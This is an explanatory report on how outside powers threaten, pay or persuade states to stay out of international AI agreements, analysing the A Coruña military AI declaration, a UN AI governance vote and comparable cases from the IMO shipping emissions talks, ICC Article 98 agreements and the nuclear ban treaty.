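# Pressure on states to stay out of international AI agreements

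## AI agreements and the ways a state can stay out of them

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are texts in which governments set out common principles, rules or plans for developing and using AI. Governments write them at summits, in the United Nations, in regional organisations and in small groups of allies. Some only state good intentions, while others would give states legal duties once in force.

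A government deciding whether to join such an agreement may face pressure from another state, which may threaten it, pay it, or promise it computer chips, investment or military help. The state applying the pressure is called an "outside power" here, whether or not it takes part in the talks itself. It may want the other state to stay out, which covers not signing, not ratifying, voting against or abstaining on adoption, and withdrawing after joining. Or it may want help weakening the agreement by changing its text, scope or legal force so that it requires less of its members.

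Governments also stay out for their own reasons. They may dislike the text, lack the money to carry it out, or prefer not to be bound. A list of signatories does not show whether an absent state gave in to a threat or never wanted to join.

### Kinds of agreement

The least demanding kind of agreement is the summit declaration. Ministers or heads of government meet for a day or two and publish a statement, and each government decides whether to endorse it. One example is *Pathways to Action*, from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which Spain hosted in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. In it, the endorsing states "invite" governments, companies and others to test military AI systems, review their legality and keep people accountable for their use (REAIM, 2026). They are to build confidence "on a voluntary basis" and to share information only where national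 security allows.

A UN General Assembly resolution has a wider reach, since all 193 member states can vote on it, but it is only a recommendation unless it concerns the UN's own budget or internal affairs. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian technology site CNews, in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), gives 42 abstentions, but 47 is probably correct because it appears in a report based on the UN's own press release. The full Assembly takes up the draft in December.

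A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves much of the detail to later decisions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened one on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding treaty in its field, but it has not yet taken effect. It first needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a three-month waiting period, as LexBlog explains. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories but only one ratification, by the EU. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from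 member states, fifteen of which have signed. Given the waiting period, the convention cannot take effect before February 2027.

A narrower treaty that mentions AI is already in force. Britain and Germany signed the Kensington Treaty on friendship and cooperation in July 2025, and it took effect on 8 October 2026, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026). It creates a legal duty to cooperate more closely on AI, among many other subjects, rather than a legal limit on what either country may build.

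Finally, coalitions are groups of states that gather around a leading power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, rests on a non-binding declaration with 24 signatories. It also reports that 29 countries have signed the agreement to set up China's project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

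As of December 2026, the Kensington Treaty is in force for two countries. The Council of Europe convention is not yet in force, and the A Coruña declaration, the UN draft and the Pax Silica declaration have no legal force. WAICO's founding agreement concerns a platform for cooperation, and Tanner and colleagues mention no limits on AI systems in it.

### Where a state can drop out

A treaty begins with a mandate, a decision to negotiate on a particular subject. States that want no treaty can try to block the mandate or keep it vague. In November 2026, the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to work on an accord about autonomous weapons within two years but did not commit to binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Those talks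 run by consensus, so one objecting state can stop a text, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) points out.

During the negotiation, a state can stay away, attend without doing much, or take part in order to weaken the text. The negotiators then adopt the text by approving its final wording. Under majority voting, an abstention does not block the text but leaves it with narrower support. Russia's draft passed with the support of 79 states, or 43 per cent of the 183 that voted or abstained by EconoTimes's count.

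By signing a treaty, a government declares support for it; by ratifying, usually after its parliament has agreed, it accepts the treaty as binding and becomes a party. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, explains that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state can end that duty, and stay out of the treaty, by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. A signatory may also delay ratification for ordinary reasons, such as finding parliamentary time, consulting between ministries, and checking whether domestic law complies. Portfolio adds a more political reason. Once the AI convention takes effect, a conference of its parties will begin to interpret it and monitor how members carry it out,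 and some governments may be in no hurry for that. Slow ratification alone is therefore poor evidence that a government has been pressured.

Finally, a state can withdraw from an agreement it has joined. Russia joined the European convention for the prevention of torture in 1998 and left it on 1 November 2026, which ended the right of the convention's committee to monitor Russian places of detention, according to UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture*. Summit declarations require no ratification or formal withdrawal, so a government that changes its mind can just decline to endorse the next one. The United States endorsed the outcomes of the REAIM summits of 2023 and 2024 but not that of 2026. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the United States also voted in October 2025 against a UN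 resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, and the working groups and meetings for its own 2023 declaration on the subject ended when the administration changed.

### Why anyone would bother about a pledge without legal force

One reason an outside power might try to keep states out of a non-binding declaration is that people count the endorsements. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by Harjani and Liu from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, treats endorsements as a measure of support for limits on military AI. A low count is useful to a government that opposes such limits. Portfolio also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who argues that even signing a treaty not yet in force improves a government's reputation, since it can present itself as a supporter of AI rules based on human rights.

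Non-binding texts also tend to lead to further agreements, so an outside power that expects binding rules to follow has a reason to act while the text is still only a pledge. After the Seoul summit of 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea took their ideas to the UN General Assembly, which adopted a first resolution on military AI that year and a second in 2025. The second called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which Just Security expected to help lead to a formal working group. The United States evidently also expected the process to go further. It explained its October 2025 vote by citing the risk of "creating a global governance regime" with central control over AI and over American forces.

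A government also loses little by giving way at this stage. If it drops a non-binding declaration, it gives up no market access and no vote in a governing body, so a modest threat or favour could be enough. But the outside power gains little from one missing name on a voluntary text, so pressure over declarations should take the form of hints and phone calls more often than sanctions.

### Threat, offer and persuasion

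The three ways of influencing a state differ in how they change its position relative to a baseline, b, which is what the state could expect from the outside power (trade, aid, chips, protection) if that power had never brought up the agreement. Let v be the value the state sees in joining over staying out.

A threat is a declared penalty, p, that leaves the state worse off than before if it joins. Joining now yields b + v − p, and staying out still yields b. An offer is a declared reward, r, that leaves the state better off than before if it stays out. Joining still yields b + v, and staying out now yields b + r. In persuasion, the outside power argues that the agreement is worth less than the state had thought. If the argument succeeds, v falls, but p and r don't change.

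A penalty for joining and an equally large reward for staying out have the same effect on a state's decision, since it joins only if v exceeds p in the first case and r in the second. But only the penalty can make the state worse off. Under the threat of a penalty, a state that wanted to join (v > 0) must either bear the penalty or give up the agreement. If it is offered a reward instead, it can still refuse and join as planned.

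In practice, disputes over whether a state is making a threat or an offer are mostly about the baseline, meaning what it would have done otherwise. For example, a supplier state might announce that it will renew the export licence under which a country buys AI chips only if that country stays out of a treaty. This is a threat if the supplier would have renewed the licence anyway, and an offer if it would have refused. Because the wording is the same in both cases, the only way to tell is to look at earlier renewals, existing contracts and promises made before the treaty came up.

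### Three tests

Three criteria can distinguish pressure from free choice. First, there should be a documented demand concerning the agreement in question, such as a letter, a speech, a leaked cable or an official's on-the-record account. Second, the state's earlier votes or statements should show that it changed its position after the demand. Third, there should be no better domestic explanation for the change, such as a new government, a new defence strategy, an industry with something to lose, or dislike of a new clause.

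If all three conditions hold, the pressure is proven, and so is its effect, as far as an effect of this kind can be proven. If credible people describe a demand that nobody has documented, it counts as reported pressure. If a government gives its own reason for staying out and its conduct fits that reason, the natural reading is that it chose freely. A documented demand that changes no government's decision still counts as pressure, but as failed pressure. The tests are biased because they protect outside powers against false accusation better than they protect small states against secret threats. A demand that both sides keep quiet will not pass the first test, so a case stays open when evidence is missing.

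Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, said that Western countries had tried to prevent the adoption of the draft put to a UN vote in November 2026. Russia was the draft's main sponsor, and CNews's account of his remarks names no country that received a demand. The states that held back gave their own reasons. Zambia said it abstained because developing countries had no secured funds to take part properly in the UN's next dialogue on AI governance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly to procedure. This evidence does not substantiate Chumakov's accusation.

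### A Coruña, February 2026

The summit in A Coruña is a harder case, and people are likely to cite it as an example of American pressure. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026, for Reuters) reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and that the United States and China did not. According to RSIS, the earlier outcomes received more than 50 endorsements in 2023 and more than 60 in 2024. Several attendees and delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of those relations, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

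The United States' decision to stay out needs little explanation. Its defence department had published an AI strategy in January that calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and the country had voted against the UN resolution on the same subject three months before. China's reasons are less clear. According to Just Security, it objected in 2024 mainly to language on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons. The 2026 text has no such language, and Waldersee reports no new Chinese reason.

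The relevant group is the other 48 states. No delegate in Waldersee's report mentions a demand from Washington or anyone else, and the remark about hesitation concerns joint agreements in general, not this one in particular. Without a reported demand, there is also no date from which to measure a change of position. Endorsements did fall from more than 60 to 35, but much else happened over those seventeen months. The summit was delayed, for example, and RSIS attributes some loss of momentum to that delay.

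A state's own concerns may also explain why it stays out. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, and this text was meant to be more practical than its predecessors. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. A state with that fear may stay out without any outside pressure.

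Later events weaken the case further. RSIS counted 40 endorsements by 26 February, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 names by July. At least ten governments therefore endorsed the text after the summit. A state's absence on the day does not show whether it had been warned against signing or needed more time to clear the text. The most exposed states did not clearly hold back either. Ukraine, which depends on American weapons and intelligence, signed on the day. Denmark, which had most to fear from the dispute over Greenland that winter, is on the ministry's list.

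Hesitation to sign is weak evidence of pressure because it is common with and without pressure. Suppose 70 in 100 states under a secret demand to stay out would fail to sign on the first day, as would 55 in 100 states under no demand. A state's failure to sign then multiplies the odds of a demand by 70/55, or about 1.3, which would raise an initial estimate of 10 per cent to about 12. A letter containing the demand would be much stronger evidence, since such letters hardly ever exist where there was no pressure.

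The delegates may well have been describing governments that waited because they guessed a joint text might annoy Washington at a bad moment. That would be an effect of American power, but it would not be a threat. A threat requires a declared penalty, and Washington would have declared none that it could later withdraw or deny.

### Paris, Delhi and the American objection

Almost exactly a year earlier, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the United States and Britain openly refused to sign the declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Sixty-one countries did sign, among them China, India, Japan and Canada, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Britain said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with national security. Britain had signed the Council of Europe convention five months before, and it went on to sign in A Coruña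 when the United States did not, so there is some reason to believe its explanation rather than assume that it was following Washington.

Vice President JD Vance also warned in Paris that some governments were thinking of "tightening screws" on American technology companies and that America would not accept it. This was a documented public demand, but it does not count as pressure to stay out of the declaration. It concerned how countries regulate companies at home, Vance attached no penalty to signing in the remarks that ITPro quotes, and 61 countries signed.

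The United States gave its fullest case against global AI governance at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, where Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, led its delegation. According to the White House's summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios argued that sovereignty in AI means owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people, which does not require building all of it at home. He said poorer countries were falling behind in adoption at a decisive moment and should use AI in health care, schools, energy, farming and public services. He argued that governments should reject global governance because bureaucracies and central control would hinder adoption. In Paris, Vance said that early restrictions would favour established firms and paralyse a promising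 technology. In explaining the October 2025 vote, American officials called settling the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty.

This is a serious position, and it offers something many governments want. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. But the UN's scientific panel on AI reported that the gap between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops as well as unequal access to it. By the panel's count, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers. If the panel is right, a country that buys American systems closes the gap in access but not the gap in influence. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, went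 further in September 2026 and accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly, though China has its own interests in the matter. The strength of the position depends largely on whether the harms of AI stay within borders. To the extent that they do, each state can regulate for itself, and a common regime mainly adds delay. Harms that cross borders are a different problem, because a sovereign state still cannot regulate its neighbour's systems.

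Kratsios also announced help for countries that adopt American AI: a new World Bank fund, financing from several US agencies, volunteers to assist with deployment, and the inclusion of partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages. According to the White House summary, none of these programmes requires a country to stay out of global agreements, although Kratsios urged countries to reject global AI governance in the same speech. As long as a country can sign a UN text and still receive the money, the programmes benefit it whichever way it decides, and the speech is persuasion rather than an offer of money for staying out. A government that stays out because it finds the American argument convincing has made a free choice, even if it then buys American chips.

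## Recognising threats against states that want to join

The fullest recent record of a great power threatening states over an international agreement comes from shipping, not AI. In 2025 the United States set out to stop new rules on ships' emissions at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates the industry. Washington made its demands in public, the IMO recorded the deciding vote country by country, and diplomats told reporters what they had heard in private. This evidence allows all three tests for pressure to be applied: a documented demand, a later change of position, and the lack of a better domestic explanation.

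### From approval to adjournment

In 2023 the IMO's members agreed unanimously to bring shipping to net-zero emissions by about 2050. They then negotiated the Net-Zero Framework, a set of amendments to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Ships above 5,000 gross tonnage would have to emit less greenhouse gas for each unit of energy they use. Ships that missed the targets would pay $100 or $380 per tonne of excess emissions, depending on how far they fell short. The money would go into a fund that rewards cleaner ships and helps developing countries. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* cites an estimate that the payments would raise $11–12 billion a year between 2028 and 2030.

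The first American warning, in April 2025, did not stop the committee from approving the framework. Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* reports that the United States called carbon pricing "blatantly unfair", walked out halfway through the session and urged others to follow. E&E News' *Trump tries to sink shipping talks with new climate attack* reports that it also wrote to participating governments, threatening "reciprocal measures" to offset any fees on American ships. The framework passed by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Several Pacific island states abstained because they thought the rules too weak.

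After approving the amendments, IMO members still had to adopt them at a special session in October. Under the IMO's tacit acceptance procedure, an adopted rule takes effect unless enough states object, so October was the best remaining chance to stop the framework. The American warnings became more specific as the session approached. On 12 August Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, put other IMO members "on notice" that the United States would seek their support and would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the framework passed. Marco Rubio was secretary of state, and the other three signatories headed the departments of commerce, energy and transportation. A State Department spokesperson then named the likely penalties as "tariffs, visa restrictions, or port levies", in an email that E&E News quoted in *Trump threatens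 to use tariffs to derail global climate measure*. Shortly before the October session, the United States published a longer list of possible penalties for nations that sponsored the framework, including limits on access to American ports, port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions, according to *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

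The private warnings seem to have been harsher. In *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, by Friedman, Bearak and Smialek of the New York Times, nine diplomats described phone calls from Rubio to small Caribbean and Latin American countries, and delegations being summoned to the US embassy in London. A Philippine negotiator was reportedly told that the country's sailors would lose access to American ports, and a Jamaican negotiator that he would never be able to visit the United States again. The reporters heard both stories second-hand, from a European diplomat and, for Jamaica, also from an American close to the talks. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) cites eight European envoys, officials and observers who confirmed that delegates had reported threats of personal consequences.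 One European official mentioned relatives losing their visas.

The White House, the State Department and the Energy Department denied making personal threats, but did not deny the campaign. Senior officials told Friedman and her co-authors that they had openly set out the consequences for countries that supported the fee, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at a public event that he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries. The American government's own statements therefore prove the threats against countries, while the personal threats are reported.

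The session ran from 14 to 17 October. The United States and Saudi Arabia tried first to block the agenda and then to change the adoption procedure so that governments would have to accept the rules explicitly. On the last morning, Brazil asked for a vote on the framework. Singapore raised the possibility of adjourning, and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on postponing the matter for a year. According to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, the IMO's lawyers advised that a procedural motion takes precedence over a substantive one, so the members voted on the delay first. It passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent. The IMO (2025) announced that members would keep working towards consensus in the meantime.

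### Which states moved, and what they had at stake

Climate Home News (2025) compared the two votes and named states that had backed the framework in April but then supported the delay or abstained. The table lists what each of these states could have lost in a dispute with Washington at the time, and other reasons it may have had for wanting a delay.

| States that backed the framework in April | Vote in October | Exposure to the United States | Other possible reasons |
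|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, Panama, Bahamas, Saint Kitts and Nevis | For delay | Port fees on ships under their flags could drive owners to other registers | Owners on their registers would pay the new charges |
| China | For delay | American port fees on Chinese ships, in force from 14 October | Higher freight costs for a very large exporter |
| India | For delay | Tariffs of 50 per cent since August, with trade talks under way | Higher freight costs, doubts about the fund |
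| Colombia | For delay | Washington had revoked its president's visa in September | Exports of oil and coal |
| Kenya | For delay | Its duty-free access to the American market had lapsed on 30 September | Higher freight costs |
| Greece, Cyprus | Abstained | Large fleets that call at American ports | Shipowners opposed to the charges |
| Japan, South Korea | Abstained | Tariff negotiations and reliance on American defence | Large shipping and shipbuilding industries |
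| New Zealand | Abstained | Tariffs | Long distances to its markets |

Exposure to the United States explains little by itself, because nearly every state is exposed in some way. Mexico, which sends about four-fifths of its exports there, voted against the delay. Brazil and Denmark also voted against it, although Brazil had faced American tariffs of 50 per cent on many goods since August and Denmark was in a dispute with Washington over Greenland.

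The states with large ship registers are a better fit. A register earns its income from shipowners who can move to another flag within weeks, so a port fee tied to the flag would hit that income directly. These states also mattered more than their size suggests, because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an adopted IMO rule by objecting in writing, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* points out, and a few registers hold much of that tonnage. Anita Mäkinen, a Finnish delegate, told Dialogue Earth that American lobbying had concentrated on small island states and "big flag states". This group's votes also changed.

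China is the weakest fit. It was already in an open trade conflict with the United States and had shown in 2025 that it was willing to retaliate, so it seems unlikely that fear of further port fees changed its vote. Greece is an intermediate case. Its shipowners control one of the world's largest merchant fleets, and some of them have invested heavily in vessels that run on liquefied natural gas and sided with the framework's opponents, according to Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again*. Even without threats, the Greek government might have abstained to suit its own industry.

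### How much of the change the threats explain

The 16 votes against the framework in April and the 57 votes to delay it in October are not comparable. According to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*, 103 states voted or abstained in April and 127 did in October, so at least 24 of the October delegations had neither voted nor abstained in April. In April, 63 states voted to approve the framework, but in October only 49 voted against delaying it, so at least 14 April supporters no longer voted to go ahead. The real number is probably higher, since some of the 49 were Pacific states that had abstained in April.

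States were also voting on a different question this time, whether to adjourn for a year. Seas At Risk stresses that those that voted for adjournment or abstained did not necessarily oppose the framework. A government with doubts could ask for another year without going back on its April vote, and so could one that feared Washington, without having to say why.

Some of the doubts about the framework were real. Benoit Bardouille, who represented Dominica, told Dialogue Earth that many Caribbean states depend heavily on imports and that he feared higher shipping costs would raise consumer prices. Papua New Guinea's delegate had similar worries, and both wanted to know how the fund's money would be shared out. Tristan Smith of University College London (UCL), who supports the framework, called such concerns "very legitimate". His group estimated that the framework could raise transport costs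 in global trade by about 5 per cent in 2028 and by at least 20 per cent by 2035.

The American case rested on the same concern. Rubio and his colleagues called the framework a global carbon tax on Americans, levied by an unaccountable UN body, and said it would raise the cost of energy, transport and cruises. They were right that costs would rise. The effect on shop prices depends on how much of the final price is freight. If freight is 5 per cent of a product's price, a 20 per cent rise in freight costs adds 1 per cent to that price. The share is usually higher on a small island that imports most of its food, so the argument is stronger for Dominica than for the United States.

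Other parts of the statement are less convincing. It warned of fees of millions of dollars for "even small vessels", though ships below 5,000 gross tonnage would be exempt. It also said the rules excluded liquefied natural gas and biofuels, but a ship could keep using any fuel and pay for emissions above its target. It presented the framework as a benefit to China, but China then voted to postpone it. Still, the cost argument is a sufficient reason for the United States to stay out, and other governments could accept it freely. The list of penalties for governments that did not accept it turned the campaign from persuasion into threat.

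In India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, UCL's shipping researchers called American and Saudi pressure "central" but found the overall shift "difficult to decompose". Bloomberg Government's *How Trump Pressured Nations to Delay a Carbon Tax on Shipping* (2025) attributes the outcome "in part" to the American campaign. A State Department official told Friedman and her co-authors that Washington's work with Saudi Arabia made it easier for states that already had reservations to vote against the framework, which also makes the causes hard to separate. A threat can give a state that already has doubts a further reason to act on them.

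The week after the vote, the IMO held technical talks on carrying out the framework, and many of the states that had just resisted adopting it were negotiating its details again, according to the UCL assessment in India Shipping News. At a later meeting, 16 states that had supported the delay or abstained took an active part in discussing the fund and the rewards for clean fuels, and only four countries refused to engage, according to another UCL analysis in Sea and Job. Most of the 16 would probably not have taken part if they had wanted to stop the charge.

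In spring 2026, at a regular committee meeting with no decisive vote on the agenda, 59 states accepted the framework as the basis for further work. World Ports' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, another UCL analysis, counts five states that went from supporting the delay to backing the framework, ten that had abstained or taken no position and now backed it, and two that moved the other way. Another 25 that had voted in October, 14 for the delay and 11 against, took no position. These movements do not quite add up to 59, so the direction is more reliable than the exact numbers. According to Sea and Job's report on the meeting, Colombia and Kenya were among those speaking in favour. States would behave this way if they liked the framework and feared being on the losing side of a recorded vote against Washington, but also if they had wanted more time and then used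 it.

The threats could have changed the outcome by moving only a few states. Lloyd's List reports that the motion to adjourn needed 54 of the 106 votes cast, so it would have failed if four of its 57 supporters had voted against it. Five of them were backing the framework again within seven months. Defeating the motion would not have guaranteed adoption, which needed a larger majority. But it seems more likely than not that without the threats the session would not have ended in a postponement, even if they explain only a minority of the 57 votes. The evidence is still too mixed to prove that they changed the vote of any particular state, other than those with large registers.

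### The second delay

The IMO had planned to resume the special session on 4 December 2026 but did not. A working group in November failed to agree on a text, and several delegations now argued that MARPOL's rules on air pollution could not include any mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). On 30 November the IMO gave the day reserved for the vote to its regular committee, which postponed the decision until 2027.

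Most countries still backed the core of the framework, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). But the meeting approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. The text replaces the two levels of emissions targets with a single one that splits in two at an unspecified later date. It also lets shipping companies invest in projects to cut emissions, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The investment option came from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. If members prefer this version, they would have to approve it in April 2027 and adopt it that October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize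 ships*. Ships would then have to comply from 2030. Tuvalu's transport minister said his country might take the matter to international courts.

American threats do not explain this second delay in the same way as the first. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WSOC-TV, mentions the threats of 2025 but describes no new ones. Wars had disrupted oil supplies and made governments more anxious about energy, and the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that the situation had changed from 18 months earlier. But the states that wanted the original framework faced a second delay only because they had lost the vote in 2025. A threat that wins only a postponement can still weaken the text. In this case, the year's delay gave opponents time to propose alternatives, and the members' preference for consensus then gave those alternatives more weight than their level of support justified.

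### Article 98 agreements

When more than a hundred governments take part in a single vote, their motives are hard to separate. An earlier American campaign over the International Criminal Court (ICC) dealt with states one at a time and lasted for years, so it shows more clearly which states resist pressure.

The International Criminal Court began work in 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute. It can try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity committed on a member state's territory, even if the accused are citizens of a country that never joined. The United States had not joined and feared politically motivated cases against its soldiers and officials. It asked other governments to promise never to hand over Americans to the court without US consent. People called these promises Article 98 agreements, after the article of the Rome Statute that bars the court from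 requesting a surrender that would break certain existing agreements. People disagreed about whether that article was meant to cover deals made after the statute that protected nearly all of a country's citizens.

President George W. Bush signed the American Service-Members' Protection Act on 2 August 2002. From 1 July 2003, it barred most US military aid to members of the International Criminal Court. The act exempted NATO members and certain other allies, including Japan, Australia and Israel, and allowed the president to waive the ban for a state that signed an Article 98 agreement, which was a promise not to surrender Americans to the court. The Bush administration suspended military aid to 35 countries on the day the ban took effect. At the end of 2004, Congress passed the Nethercutt Amendment, which also cut some economic aid.

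Since these countries already received the aid and could have expected it to continue, this was a threat rather than the withdrawal of an offer. A government could keep the money only by staying out of the court, or by joining and signing the bilateral agreement. Signing weakened the Rome Statute by reducing what the statute required of that member in practice.

By the middle of the decade the United States reported more than 100 agreements, but fewer than half of the signatories were members of the court, and many never put the agreement through their parliaments. More than 50 governments publicly refused. Members of the court that did not sign and lost aid included Brazil, South Africa, Peru, Ecuador, Costa Rica, Mali and Trinidad and Tobago. Colombia, which depended on American military help in its civil war, was on the list of 35 in July 2003 and signed that September.

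In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), the political scientist Judith Kelley examined why some members of the court refused the American request and others agreed to it. It is hard to tell whether treaties change behaviour, because states tend to join treaties they would have complied with anyway. The American campaign helped with this problem because members had joined the court before Washington asked them for something that many of them thought would break their commitment. Kelley could therefore observe how they behaved when keeping it became difficult. She found that members were more likely to refuse if they placed a high value on the court or had a stronger rule of law at home. The second finding suggests that some governments refused partly because they had given their word, and not only because they valued the court.

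Kelley's finding is good evidence that threats to cut aid do not always work, but it applies only partly to a government that has not yet joined an agreement, because that government has no commitment to keep. If some of the resistance Kelley found came from states having already ratified, an outside power should find it easier to stop a ratification than to undo one.

The refusing states also had help from another large power. On 30 September 2002 the European Union, whose members all belonged to the court or were about to, adopted guiding principles on the agreements Washington was proposing. It concluded that these agreements would conflict with members' duties under the Rome Statute. It still allowed a narrower kind, which would cover only people whom the United States had officially sent abroad and would guarantee that suspects did not escape justice. Countries hoping to join the EU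 could therefore answer Washington with a common European position, and they had a strong reason to do so. Romania had already signed an agreement with the United States that August, but never ratified it.

The cuts eventually became a burden for Washington. American commanders complained that they were losing contact with Latin American officers and that China was stepping in to train them. In March 2006 Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, compared the policy to the country shooting itself in the foot. That autumn President Bush waived the training restrictions for 21 countries, and Congress removed those restrictions from the law. Congress repealed the rest of the ban on military aid in January 2008 and let the Nethercutt Amendment lapse in 2009. Governments that had held out for five or six years regained most of their access without signing.

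### Two letters about the nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from developing, possessing or hosting nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. The nuclear powers boycotted the negotiations. The United States later sent at least two written warnings about the treaty, which had different results.

Sweden had voted to adopt the treaty. In August 2017 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that James Mattis, the American defence secretary, had written to his Swedish counterpart, Peter Hultqvist. According to the newspaper, Mattis warned that signing would damage defence cooperation between the two countries and Sweden's chances of NATO support in a crisis. Sweden was outside NATO at the time and had been building up that cooperation since Russia's seizure of Crimea. The government ordered an inquiry, which in January 2019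 advised against signing. That July, Foreign Minister Margot Wallström announced that Sweden would not sign the treaty in its current form.

The sequence of events is consistent with a successful threat, but the case does not easily pass the third test. The inquiry found faults in the treaty, including unclear definitions and weak verification provisions. Sweden's defence planning also increasingly depended on NATO, regardless of what Mattis wrote, and the governing coalition had disagreed about the treaty from the start. The reported letter probably strengthened the position of ministers who already opposed signing, so the case counts as reported pressure with an uncertain effect.

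The United States sent the second letter to many states at once. The Associated Press obtained it in October 2020, when the treaty was three ratifications short of the 50 it needed to take effect. In it, the United States told governments that had ratified that they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw. None withdrew, and Jamaica, Nauru and Honduras ratified within days. The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021.

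The wording of the 2020 letter explains some of the difference. It acknowledged each state's sovereign right to ratify and declared no penalty for staying in, so it counts as persuasion under the definitions used here, though a small country might have taken it as a threat. Mattis reportedly named something specific that Sweden would lose. The recipients also differed. Sweden was still deciding and wanted something from Washington that no other country could supply. The governments that received the 2020 letter had already ratified, and most of them did not rely on American nuclear protection. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

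### What the law says about coercion

A state that gives in to a threat might hope to undo the result under one of three articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 50, a state may withdraw its consent to a treaty if another negotiating state obtained that consent by corrupting its representative. Under Article 51, consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the representative personally. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state brought it about by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter.

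All three articles protect states from being forced into a treaty by cancelling consent they gave, so they don't help a state coerced into staying out, which never consented. If the account of the Jamaican negotiator is accurate, American officials threatened to bar him from their country for life, which is the kind of personal threat Article 51 addresses. But a vote to adjourn a meeting is not consent to be bound by a treaty, so the article has nothing to cancel. Article 50 also covers only corruption by another negotiating state, so it doesn't apply if an outside power stays away from the talks and bribes a delegate.

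An Article 98 agreement is different because it is itself a treaty that a state signed under pressure. The convention still offers little help, because Article 52 covers only force and the United States threatened to stop military aid. When governments negotiated the convention in 1968 and 1969, 19 of them, mostly developing countries, proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Western states objected that almost any hard bargain could then make a treaty void. The 19 withdrew their proposal, and in exchange the conference adopted a separate declaration that condemns military, political or economic pressure to make a state perform "any act relating to the conclusion of a treaty". That wording could cover a forced vote or a forced withdrawal of support, but the declaration is not binding, and no state can use it to have a vote set aside.

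Customary international law also has a rule against intervening in another state's affairs. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when a state uses coercion over matters that another state may decide freely, and it listed foreign policy among those matters. The decision whether to join a treaty seems to be a clear example.

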